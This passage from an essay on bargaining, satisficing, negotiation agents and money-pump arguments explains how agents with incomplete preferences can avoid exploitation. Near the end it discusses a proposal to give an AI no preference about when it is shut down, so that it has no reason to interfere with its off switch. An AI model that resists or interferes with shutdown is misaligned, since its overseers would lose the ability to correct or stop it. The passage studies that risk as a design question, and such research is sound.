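This verdict is hard to derive from bargaining over a single dinner. The curry is the worst dish for the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, and without a deal they would have a 40% chance of getting the pie. They have no reason to give up that chance for guaranteed curry unless they get something in return. They might get that from another decision that matters more to them, so whether the bargain covers that decision is crucial.

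### One grand bargain or many small ones

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show why with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and in common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, the donation matters far more than the killing. Under common-sense morality, the killing matters far more than the donation. Each cell gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second:

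| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny settles both questions together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Each theory prevails on the question where its stakes are higher. With the disagreement point at −10 for both theories, each gains 19, and the product of the gains is 361. Firms and governments make the same kind of trade when they negotiate several issues as a package.

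If Jenny settles the questions separately, she flips a coin for each. With only two options, multiplying one theory's scores by any positive number does not change which solution maximizes the Nash product, so the result is the same even if one theory has more at stake. Stakes affect the result only relative to other things that matter under the same theory, and a separate bargain leaves those out. The two coin flips give each of the four combinations a 25% chance, so Jenny's expected score is 0 under both theories, while the joint bargain gives her 9 under both.

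Nobody can bargain once over everything they will ever decide, which would be the obvious remedy, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard any smaller scope as arbitrary. Averaging avoids the difficulty if the scales are fixed in advance and the theories treat the questions as separable, since Jenny can then maximise each part of the sum on its own. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same dilemma for their parliament and recommend using common sense to decide when to convene it. They also describe a cycle that arises when three equally probable theories rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Geometric rationality with fixed zero points can't produce such a cycle, because it assigns each option a single number.

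Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a principled limit on the scope of the bargain, under which a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations, so Jenny should make the joint bargain. This handles Jenny's case well, but it also means that two people with the same credences and the same future choices may have to act differently because one can plan further ahead. It also gives no help with a choice that Jenny could not have foreseen.

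Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that at least one version of averaging is better than bargaining. In the version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they concluded only that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### What counts as disagreement inside one head

If Ana and her employer fail to agree, she doesn't get the job, and that outcome is the disagreement point. No such event fixes a disagreement point between her wish for money and her wish for time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the theorist has to choose one, and they suggest several. One is the worst score available under each moral theory, even if no single option gives all of those scores. Another is a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. A third is some outside standard, such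 as doing nothing.

The choice can change what Ana does. The table shows the product of her gains for several disagreement points, with equal weights. A dash means a package is worse than disagreement under at least one function, which rules it out.

| Disagreement point | Values under u1 and u2 | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A current job with good pay | 0.4, 0 | 0.06 | – | 0.05 |
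| Worst package for each function | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Coin flip between X and Y | 0.55, 0.55 | – | – | – |

A well-paid current job strengthens the case for pay and makes X the best of the three. If the coin flip is the disagreement outcome, no sure package is good enough and Ana is left with the flip.

Using the worst available option also lets the employer steer Ana towards X with the night-shift package, as it could when she rescaled each function to its range. If that package's values, 0 under u1 and −1 under u2, become the disagreement point, X scores 1.1, Z scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst scores only among options that no other option beats under every theory, so that the night shifts have no effect. They point out that a similar repair works for averaging, so the problem does not favour either approach.

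Kaczmarek and colleagues define the disagreement point by analogy with markets. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and without a contract each spends its share as it likes. In one of their cases, Jane divides her credence equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is wrong. Let f, c and m be the shares of her savings that go to a fertility programme, a contraception programme and malaria nets. The scores under the two theories are 10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m. Without a contract, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, the effects cancel out, and both scores are 0. The Nash solution is for the representatives to spend everything on nets, which raises both scores to 3.

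For choices that cannot be divided, such as Ana's packages, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. The disagreement point is the coin flip in the last row of the table. The representatives would have agreed to Z if it had scored 0.6 under both functions, but at 0.5 they prefer the coin flip.

The disagreement point also affects how much an improbable theory can influence a decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. Because there are so many insects, averaging across theories can still imply that she should devote her life to them. Bargaining resists this because multiplying the stakes under one theory doesn't change the outcome, but an improbable theory can still determine the result. Suppose that under a theory with 99% credence, option A scores 1, option B scores 0 and disagreement scores −1,000.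 Under a rival theory with 1% credence, A scores 0, B scores 1 and disagreement scores −1. The Nash solution is B, because under the more probable theory almost all of the gain comes from avoiding disagreement, and it matters little which option does so.

### Who the parties are and how much each counts

Under moral uncertainty, the weights are credences, so their meaning is clear. Ana's case is harder if she is divided rather than uncertain, because there is no fact whose probability the weights could express. She has to decide how much say each side of her should have. She may not need to decide precisely, since Z is the best sure package for any weight between about 30% and 70%.

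However, even a very small weight can matter a great deal. Suppose Ana gives a weight of 1% to a third function under which X is worth exactly as much as disagreement. The product for X is then 0, which rules X out. If X were worth even 0.001 under that function, the function would lower X's score by only about 7%. The rule therefore needs very accurate zero points, because a tiny error in one can determine whether X is ruled out.

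Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference when credences are the exponents, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note. If a theory with a weight of 0.5 becomes two copies with weights of 0.25, its factor in the product stays the same because x^0.25 × x^0.25 = x^0.5. This is an advantage over following one's most probable theory, where a person who believes in utilitarianism but is torn between ten varieties of it may end up following a rival theory because it has more credence than any single variety.

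Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash product without exponents, because credences already determine each representative's share of the resources. They consider the omission unimportant for their purposes, but it matters when a representative is split into copies. Suppose two representatives can divide a gain of 1 in any proportion, and the first gets g. The product g × (1 − g) is largest when each gets half. If two identical copies replace the first representative, each with half of its resources, the disagreement point does not move, but the product becomes g² × (1 − g), and the side with two copies gets 2/3. An adviser who uses this version therefore needs a rule for counting theories.

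Even with exponents, splitting a preference changes the result if the parts care about different things. Garrabrant describes a person who puts a weight of 2/3 on saving the world and 1/3 on playing video games. The person might be in any of five situations, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of work in situation n does n units of good. If the wish to play is a single party that cares about total playing time across all five situations, the Nash solution is to only play in situations 1 and 2 and only work in the other three.

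Garrabrant thinks this misdescribes the wish to play. Someone in situation 5 doesn't enjoy the games they would have played in situation 1. He therefore splits the wish into five parties with a weight of 1/15 each, and each party cares about only one situation. The solution is now to work for 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in situations 1 to 5. The total weight on playing has not changed, but the person now plays for at least a fifth of the time in every situation. Ana's wish for free time could likewise be one party that cares about her total leisure over the years, so that a deal can trade ten years of long hours for early retirement. If it is instead a separate party for each year, the deal must include some leisure in each of those ten years.

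## Replacing utility with the probability that a deal is acceptable

To treat her conflicting preferences as parties to a bargain, Ana needs a utility function for each side of herself, a disagreement point and a set of weights. Asking only whether a deal is good enough would be easier. Economists and computer scientists have built decision rules on that question, and one of these rules also provides a new justification for the Nash product.

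### Looking for a deal that is good enough

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that classical theories of choice require a person to put a value on every outcome and rank all outcomes consistently. He saw no evidence that people can or do make these calculations in complex situations. He proposed simpler rules, which economists now call satisficing. In the most basic, a person sets an aspiration level, classes every outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and takes the first option she finds that is sure to lead to a satisfactory outcome.

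Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, although $25,000 is better. Simon answers this objection by saying that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next, so he may never have to choose between the two. On any given day he needs only a minimum price.

Choosing that minimum well is harder, because the seller needs what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. Simon shows that the minimum that maximises the expected sale price equals the price the seller can expect if he waits. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so his minimum should be $15,000 on the day before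 and $16,250 on the day before that. Simon expects a seller who lacks that information about future offers to start with a high minimum and adjust it as offers come in.

Simon extends the idea to goals with no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. A job is satisfactory if it reaches a separate aspiration level for each goal, so nobody has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. A person who finds nothing satisfactory can look for more options or lower her aspirations. Aspirations tend to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find.

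Suppose Ana wants a score of at least 0.4 in both columns of her table. Only package Z qualifies. If she wants 0.6 in both, nothing qualifies. If she then lowers both levels together, Z is the first package to become satisfactory, so she is in effect following maximin. But if she insists on 0.9 under u1 and asks for only 0.1 under u2, she takes X. With satisficing, Ana doesn't have to choose weights for pay and free time, but her aspiration levels affect her choice much as weights would.

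### A program that estimates what is acceptable

In *Bargaining with Information*, Debenham describes a software agent that negotiates over several issues at once and need not have a vNM utility function. He argues that people buy a hat, a house or a company when they feel comfortable with the terms, and that they come to feel comfortable by gathering and checking information. His agent therefore estimates, for every possible deal, the probability that the opponent will accept it and the probability that the agent itself will find it acceptable in hindsight.

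The agent assumes nothing about how its opponent makes decisions. It estimates the first probability from the offers and refusals it has seen and from simple assumptions, such as that a buyer prefers lower prices. It fills in the rest using the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the probabilities that add the least to the available information.

Suppose a buyer has refused to pay $20 for an item and has offered $10. If prices are in whole dollars, the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $10 to $19, so there is a 40% chance that the buyer would accept a price of $16. If the item is worth $12 to the seller, $16 is the best price to ask because it gives the highest expected surplus, $1.60.

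Debenham's longer example adds a warranty of up to four years. The agent is the seller, and the item is worth $11 to it with no warranty, $13 with three years and $14.50 with four. (Here the agent does know its utilities.) The offers go as follows:

1. The agent asks $21 with four years' warranty, and the buyer offers $10 with none.
2. The agent asks $16 with two years, and the buyer refuses and offers $11 with one year.
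3. The agent asks $14 with two years, and the buyer refuses and offers $13 with three years.

The buyer's last offer would give the agent no surplus. Debenham calculates that the agent's best reply is to ask for $18 with a four-year warranty. The buyer would accept this with probability 0.2727, and the agent would gain $3.50, so its expected surplus is about $0.95. At $17 the probability rises to 0.3636, but the gain falls to $2.50 and the expected surplus to about $0.91.

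The probabilities depend heavily on how one counts the possibilities. Debenham's figures match a simple count. The buyer's answers so far leave 21 possible offers undecided, and six of these are no better for the buyer than four years at $18, counting that offer itself. Dividing six by 22 gives 0.2727. If one instead gives equal weight to every pattern of acceptances in which the buyer prefers lower prices and longer warranties, four years at $18 is still the best offer, but the probability that the buyer accepts it rises to 0.58 and the expected surplus is $2.04.

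How the agent treats old answers matters even more. A buyer who refused a price two days ago might accept it now, so Debenham lets the agent's confidence in past answers fade. With the same offers, the probability of acceptance then falls to 0.18 for four years at $18 and rises from 0.09 to 0.63 for one year at $13. One year at $13 now has the highest expected surplus, again about $0.95. Debenham admits that little is known about how quickly such information goes out of date. He also notes that his estimates use only the order of the possible prices, so different gaps between prices would give the same estimates.

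To estimate the second probability, the agent considers four questions:

- Do the terms suit its needs?
- Is the opponent a good party to do business with?
- Would people generally consider the deal a good one for the agent?
- Is the deal acceptable on purely subjective grounds?

Ratings and past trades can help with the second question, and market data with the third. For the fourth, someone has to enter the numbers by hand, starting with deals the agent would never accept (close to 0) and deals it would be delighted to accept (close to 1), until the result "appears satisfactory".

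The agent then combines the answers. In Debenham's example, a deal is never acceptable if the answer to the first or last question is no. If both answers are yes, the deal is certain to be acceptable if the opponent is good and the deal is fair. The probability is 0.4 if only fairness is lacking, 0.1 if only the opponent is unsuitable, and 0.05 if both are a problem. Suppose each of the four answers is yes with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the deal is acceptable is then

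0.9 × 0.9 × (0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

Debenham prints 0.75. The difference would matter to an agent with a threshold of 0.7, since the agent accepts an offer only if the offer's acceptability reaches the threshold.

Debenham suggests several strategies for making offers. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.5 is considering three prices:

| Price | Probability that the agent finds it acceptable | Probability that the opponent accepts | Product |
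|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

A greedy agent asks the high price, which it likes best among those with a real chance of success. Debenham recommends this against an opponent who is desperate to trade. A balanced agent maximises the product and asks the middle price. An accommodating agent asks the low price, which the opponent is most likely to accept and which still meets the agent's own threshold.

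A doctoral student implemented the agent in Java. In *A Foundation for Informed Negotiation*, Debenham and Simoff present a later version and suggest that an agent without a utility function could have less selfish aims, such as playing fair. Both papers mention an experiment in which two agents tried to swap a mobile phone for a digital camera, but neither compares the agent's results with those of any other method.

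### The deal that both parties are most likely to accept

Bastianello and LiCalzi, whose working paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 2019, use acceptance probabilities to explain the Nash product. They imagine two parties hiring a mediator who can recommend a deal but cannot impose it. She knows how each party ranks the deals, but not how good a deal must be before each will accept it. She estimates how likely each party is to accept each deal, and recommends the deal they are most likely to both accept.

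The mediator's estimates of the probability that a party will accept each deal must follow that party's ranking of the deals. They must also be 0 for no deal and 1 for the best deal the party could hope to get the other to accept. If the parties' thresholds are independent, the probability that both accept is the product of the two probabilities. The mediator then maximises a Nash product that has a clear meaning, which critics found lacking in a product of utilities. She can also use facts that vNM utilities leave out, such as how much money is at stake for each party.

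Bastianello and LiCalzi derive the product from four conditions on how the mediator ranks pairs of acceptance probabilities:

- Her ranking is complete and continuous, and it satisfies independence.
- She prefers a deal that both parties are sure to accept to one that both are sure to refuse.
- If one party is sure to refuse, it makes no difference to her which party it is or how likely the other is to accept.
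- If one party's probability of accepting is fixed, she is indifferent between a deal that the other accepts with probability p and a gamble with a probability p that the other is sure to accept and otherwise sure to refuse.

The last condition leads to the product. Under a weaker version, the parties' thresholds can depend on each other. An approaching deadline might make both parties less demanding. News that house prices have risen might make a seller more demanding and a buyer less so. The table shows how such links can change the recommendation. Its last three columns give the probability that both parties accept.

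| Deal | Party 1 accepts | Party 2 accepts | Independent thresholds | Strongest positive link | Strongest negative link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| B | 0.85 | 0.5 | **0.425** | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | **0.6** | 0.2 |

When the parties' demands have the strongest positive link, the probability that both accept is the lower of the two individual probabilities. The mediator then follows the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller of the parties' gains as large as possible. When the link is as negative as possible, the probability that both accept is the sum of the two probabilities minus 1, or 0 if that is negative, and she follows the relative utilitarian solution. For this mediator, choosing between the two solutions is a factual question about how the parties' demands move together, although it usually looks like a question of fairness.

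Even if she doesn't know the answer, she can discard any deal that either party has less than a 40% chance of accepting, because deal A has a 40% chance of success whatever the link.

In a less extreme example, a mediator is dividing a cake between two parties, each with a threshold, the smallest share it would accept. She is sure that party 1's threshold is at least as high as party 2's, and she considers all such pairs of thresholds equally likely. The division most likely to be accepted by both gives party 1 two thirds of the cake. If she instead multiplied the two parties' individual probabilities of accepting, she would offer party 1 about 71%. This mistake lowers the chance of agreement only slightly, from 33.3% to 32.8%. An even split has a 25% chance.

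A party does better if the mediator thinks it is hard to please. If party 1 accepts a share x of a cake with probability x², party 2 accepts a share with probability equal to that share, and their thresholds are independent, the mediator gives party 1 two thirds. Both parties therefore have a reason to exaggerate their demands. Bastianello and LiCalzi's working paper also covers talks without a mediator. In it, each party estimates how likely the other is to accept. They assume both sides know these estimates, which rules out bluffing but is a strong assumption about real negotiations.

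### How much of utility remains

Debenham's balanced strategy is very close to expected utility. It values an offer at its acceptability if the opponent accepts and at 0 otherwise, and assesses offers by their expected value. Acceptability then works as a utility function with breakdown at 0, even if it isn't called one, and someone still has to supply the numbers.

The agent can also choose a worse offer if the zero of its acceptability scale is in the wrong place. Debenham explains how an agent that knows its utility function can convert it into acceptability. A deal that barely gives a surplus scores just over 0.5, the score rises with the surplus to a maximum of 1, and any other deal scores 0. The threshold is just above 0.5. With these scores, an agent using the balanced strategy in the warranty example would ask for $15 with four years' warranty instead of $18. This offer has a 55%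 chance of success but earns only $0.50, so the expected surplus is $0.27 instead of $0.95.

The mistake arises because a deal that barely breaks even gets half the score of the best possible deal, while no deal gets zero, even though the agent considers breaking even and not trading equally good. Subtracting 0.5 from each acceptability score before multiplying makes $18 the best price again. Nash's formula avoids the problem by measuring each party's gain from the disagreement point.

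The link between acceptability and utility is general. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that any expected-utility maximiser can be described as maximising the probability of beating an uncertain benchmark. LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, gives a short derivation for money. Let U be a utility function that runs from 0 to 1, and let T be an uncertain target with

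P(T ≤ x) = U(x) for every amount x.

If a lottery pays x, the probability that it meets the target is U(x), provided the target is independent of the lottery. Averaging this probability over the lottery's prizes gives the overall probability of meeting the target, which is the lottery's expected utility. Conversely, the probabilities of meeting a target at each amount form a utility function.

For example, suppose someone's utility for amounts up to €100 is the square root of x/100. The corresponding target has a 50% chance of being €25 or less. A sure €25 therefore meets the target half the time, and so does an even chance of €100 or nothing, so the two are equally good. A person is risk-averse if her target is more likely to be low than high. If her target is fixed, her utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at that target, so a satisficer who maximises her chance of a satisfactory outcome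 also maximises expected utility.

LiCalzi concludes that neither procedure is more rational, since they produce the same choices. The target version may still be easier to use because it requires only an understanding of probabilities. But a person has to know what her target represents, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that none of their three interpretations fully convinces them. In one, the target is what she would get by walking away from the decision, which would suit many negotiations.

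The mediator's method is related to utility in a similar way. If the parties have vNM utility functions and she knows them, Bastianello and LiCalzi show that her acceptance probabilities equal the parties' expected utilities, and she recommends the ordinary Nash solution. (They also connect their method to the ordinal-Nash solution.) If she knows only the parties' rankings, she must supply the missing numbers. For each deal, she looks for a lottery that she thinks a party would be equally likely to accept, where the two possible outcomes are that party's best deal and no deal at all. This resembles the traveller's comparison of Bangkok with a gamble, except that it measures the mediator's beliefs rather than the traveller's tastes.

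The parties therefore don't have to answer questions about gambles, but the mediator's own ranking has to satisfy the vNM axioms. Where the parties' rankings don't settle which deal to recommend, the recommendation depends on her probability estimates. In the tariff example, she would recommend 1/2 or 1/3 depending on whether she put the candidate's probability of accepting a tariff t at t or √t, just as the Nash solution depended on the candidate's utility function. The method also requires each party to have a complete ranking of sure deals, so it does not cover a party with preferential gaps.

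Ana's case shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose each of her two columns has a probability of one half of being her true utility function, and she wants the package most likely to be acceptable.

| Threshold | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Z is certain to be acceptable if Ana's threshold is 0.4 and certain to be unacceptable if it is 0.6. If she is completely unsure of her threshold, she gets the same scores as when she averaged her two utility functions. An adviser who sets the threshold for her effectively decides whether she should take Z.

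A threshold of 0.4 also has to mean the same thing in both columns, so the scale problem returns. Ana can avoid it by using an outcome as her threshold, since she then needs only her ranking within each column. Suppose she will accept any package at least as good as €25,000 in cash with no job. With the earlier values for cash, this is worth 0.5 under u1 and 0.25 under u2, so Z is acceptable under both functions. If she raises the amount to €30,000, each package is acceptable under only one function, so all three tie. Tripling u2 changes neither result, but Ana still has to decide whether to use cash as the threshold and, if so, how much.

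If a person's target depends on the options available, she can make choices that no utility function fits. LiCalzi explains the Allais choices this way. Suppose her target is $2,500 with probability q and otherwise some positive amount up to $2,400. In both Allais decisions, the option with the $2,400 prize is more likely to meet the target if q is below 1/34, and the option with the $2,500 prize is more likely to meet it if q is above 1/34. With a single value of q, she can't make both of the common choices. But she might aim for $2,400 when she can have it for certain, and for the top prize when she will probably win nothing anyway, so q could be below 1/34 in the first decision and above it in the second.

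Her target has to change with the options themselves, not only with the ticket the organiser draws. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2005) identifies the sure-thing principle as the main axiom behind choices based on a benchmark, even one that depends on events. Under this principle, tickets that pay the same under both options cannot affect the choice between them. A negotiator whose target shifts with the options lacks a vNM utility function, and her adviser may have to ask what she would settle for each time the other side makes a new offer.

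## Whether a bargainer without a utility function can be exploited

A common warning is that a clever opponent could drain the money of anyone without a vNM utility function. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a new professor in 1955. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean swaps her contract three times, taking a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with the full professorship she started with, $60 poorer.

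### Why the victim must know the trades in advance

A money-pump argument is meant to show that the victim's preferences are at fault, so she must know the whole series of offers before it begins. If the dean's offers surprised her, her loss would prove little about her preferences, because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more about what will happen.

A professor who knows that there will be exactly three swaps can avoid being exploited. She sees that if she accepted the associate professorship, she would then pay to return to the full professorship. She prefers the assistant professorship to a full professorship with three bribes paid, so she stays an assistant professor, a job she prefers to her original one. Working back from the last choice in this way is called backward induction.

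The dean can defeat it by asking for money first. He offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship. She knows that she would accept the assistant professorship. If he offered the associate professorship, she would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant jobs, and would take the associate one. So at the start her choice is between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and she pays. She could have kept her job without paying by refusing every offer.

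Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational in all situations if they would force someone into a sure loss in even one possible situation. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. A negotiator may care more about how often such a situation arises and whether she can avoid the loss without changing her preferences.

### Swapping X for Y and back again

Ana's preferences contain no cycle, but she does not rank packages X and Y against each other. Suppose she holds X, which scores 1 under u1 and 0.1 under u2. Her employer offers to swap it for Y, which scores 0.1 and 1. He then offers to swap Y for X with a fee deducted, a package that scores 0.98 and 0.08. Neither swap goes against her preferences, because each raises her score under one function and lowers it under the other. But if she accepts both, she ends up with the package she started with, minus the fee.

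The pump works because a gap, unlike indifference, can remain when one option gets slightly better (a "sweetening") or slightly worse (a "souring"). If Ana were indifferent between X and Y, she would prefer Y to X minus a fee and refuse the second swap.

Bewley's inertia rule would protect her here, because she would give up X only for something she preferred to it. But the rule fails if the employer's second offer is a sweetened X that scores 1.01 and 0.11. Having refused Y, she could not trade it for this package, which beats X under both functions.

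Ana's preferences allow her to make the losing swaps but don't require her to. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone. Ana might accept Y and keep it, and then the employer has only exchanged one package for another, which may not be in his interest.

### Remembering what one has turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that agents with gaps can avoid such losses through a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. He was writing about advanced artificial agents, which some researchers expect to become expected-utility maximisers because they think any other kind of agent could be exploited. The policy works equally well for Ana. If she gives up X for Y, she must then refuse X minus a fee, because it is worse than X. Refusing does not go against her preferences, since she does not prefer X minus a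 fee to Y.

Thornley also offers a proof that the policy never requires anyone to act against a preference. It assumes that the person's strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can use backward induction. Suppose she can stop now with A or go on to a choice between B and C:

1. Suppose she goes on, and the policy then forces her to act against a preference. This means that it rules out one option, say B, because B is worse than A, and leaves her with C, even though she prefers B to C.
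2. By transitivity, C is also worse than A.
3. Both possible results of going on are therefore worse than stopping with A.
4. She could have foreseen this, so she would have stopped. This contradicts the assumption that she went on.

The policy has a forward-looking counterpart, which Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. Before she starts, Ana rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good under both functions and better under one. She may choose any remaining sequence. If she can trade X for Y and then Y for the sweetened X, she may not stay with X, but she may stop at Y or go on to the sweetened X.

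She can also use the rule when she is unsure which offers will come. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the employer will offer the sweetened X once she has Y, and she would accept it. Leaving X gives her a gamble with an even chance of Y or the sweetened X, and this gamble scores 0.555 under both functions. She has no preference between the gamble and X, so she may keep X or leave it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a similar rule more formally. An agent lists the plans still open to it and removes those it likes less than another on the list. Among the plans that remain, it avoids any that was worse than a plan available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent cannot fall into a money pump, whether its preferences would force it to accept the trades or only allow it to. The proof requires only that a chain of options, each at least as good as the next,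 never leads back to its start if it contains a strict preference. This condition is weaker than full transitivity.

The guarantee covers chance events as well as known offers. An agent that makes a new plan at each step is safe as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction does not need even that condition. But Petersen also shows that backward induction can fail without the clause about earlier plans, so the agent must remember what it could have had.

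### A pump that forces Ana to pay

Gustafsson has designed another pump, which is meant to force a person with gaps to pay. Applied to Ana, who again starts with X, it consists of up to four offers. The sequence ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. X minus one fee, scoring 0.98 and 0.08.
2. X minus two fees, scoring 0.96 and 0.06.
3. Y, scoring 0.1 and 1.
4. Y minus a fee, scoring 0.08 and 0.98.

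If she refuses everything, she keeps X. She has no preference between X and Y minus a fee, so she might accept the final offer if she reached it. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore accept Y when she can, because refusing could leave her with something worse than Y but not with anything she prefers to Y. So when the employer asks for two fees, she is choosing between paying them and getting Y, and might do either. By the same reasoning, she should pay one fee at the start, because refusing could cost her two and would not lead to anything she likes better.

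The argument depends on a precautionary principle that an agent should not enter a later choice that might leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off. Gustafsson derives this principle from the simpler pump, in which Ana swaps X for Y and then Y for X minus a fee. Ending up with X minus a fee is irrational, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. He argues that it cannot be the second, because X is no longer available and she does not prefer Y to X minus a fee. The first swap must therefore be irrational. Its rationality cannot depend on what she does next, so it is irrational even if she goes on to keep Y.

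Gustafsson admits that this conclusion may seem puzzling if Ana is certain that she will keep Y. Critics find it implausible that she should pay to avoid a later choice when nothing would prevent her from choosing well. With Thornley's policy, she ends up with X or Y and never pays. She refuses X minus two fees because she has already turned down X minus one fee, and if she refuses Y, she must also refuse Y minus a fee.

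The disagreement is about whether the rationality of a choice can depend on the past. Gustafsson assumes that it depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's policy conflicts with this assumption if rationality requires people to follow the policy. Suppose two people hold Y and are each offered X minus a fee. Under the policy, someone who gave up X to get Y must refuse, while someone who started with Y may accept.

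Sticking to earlier plans is called resolute choice, and Gustafsson considers six versions of it. The mildest, which he calls the Conservative Approach, is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that his argument against gaps would fail if rationality required this, but he sees no reason why it should. Suppose Ana has refused Y and is now offered Y minus a fee. Her only reason to refuse this inferior version was presumably that she could have had Y itself. Y is no longer available, so accepting the inferior version does not seem irrational.

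This shows at most that rationality permits Ana to depart from her plan. To protect her money, she only needs to be able to keep to the plan, and she can do so consistently with her preferences because she doesn't prefer to depart. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that she can rationally make a costly mistake than to the claim that an opponent can force her to make one.

### Do the gaps survive?

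Some critics say that a person who follows Thornley's policy is in practice closing the gaps in her preferences. If Ana always refuses X minus a fee after giving up X for Y, she behaves as if she preferred Y to X minus the fee. Thornley answers that this depends on what counts as a preference. If reliably choosing one option over another is enough, Ana has acquired a preference. But one might also require her to take every opportunity to make the preferred option more likely, which the policy does not make her do.

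The researcher John Wentworth pressed the objection in an exchange with Petersen. As Wentworth understands Petersen's rule, the agent picks one of the permissible plans at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a preference. If Ana can have X, a sweetened X, or Y, and she takes Y, she may still take the sweetened X the next time she has the same options. An observer who inferred that she prefers Y could therefore predict her next choice wrongly.

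The difference matters for Thornley's proposal that an AI should have no preference about when people shut it down, so that it has no reason to interfere with the off switch. Wentworth is concerned about what such a system does once it is running, and the fact that it could have picked another plan does little to address that concern. An employer who negotiates with Ana only once is in a similar position.

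Unexpected offers can close a gap in a more limited way. Suppose Ana gives up the sweetened X for Y, and the employer then unexpectedly offers her the ordinary X. She must refuse, although she could have chosen either X or Y if they had been her only options from the start. But Petersen proves that the choice among several options stays open if the agent has no preference between any two of them and prefers no other option to any of them.

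Suppose an agent's options fall into separate groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups. Petersen also shows that the choice is then sure to stay open among at least as many options as there are groups. This bound does not apply to Ana's full list of outcomes, because she can compare the no-deal outcome with both X and Y but cannot compare X with Y, so her options do not divide into such groups.

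### The case for an internal contract

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell argue, more ambitiously, that a person with gaps would do better by closing them. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up that veto, some of their mushroom pizzas will become anchovy and some of their anchovy pizzas will become pepperoni.

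If one kind of offer is more common, this might leave them with more anchovy than before, or with less. They can correct for that with a lottery that decides when each gives up his veto. With the right probabilities, they eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Both gain, and the contract has given the pair a complete ranking.

Ana can make the same kind of bargain between her two utility functions. Suppose she is equally likely to start with X or Y. If she starts with X, she can swap it for Y, and if she starts with Y, she can swap it for the sweetened X. The table gives her expected scores before she knows which package she will start with.

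| Plan | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever she starts with | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Swap in either case | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Keep X, but swap Y for the sweetened X | 1.005 | 0.105 |
| Swap X for Y, but keep Y | 0.1 | 1 |

If Ana refuses any swap that is worse under either function, she keeps whatever she starts with. She would do better under both functions if she dropped this rule and swapped in either case.

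Thornley replied that the argument works only against the veto rule. If Ana plans ahead using the Caprice Rule, she already rules out the plan of keeping whatever she starts with, so she needs no contract. If she does not plan ahead, she will not know what gains she is missing, so she has no reason to sign one. An outside designer who could foresee the trades might still choose to give her complete preferences.

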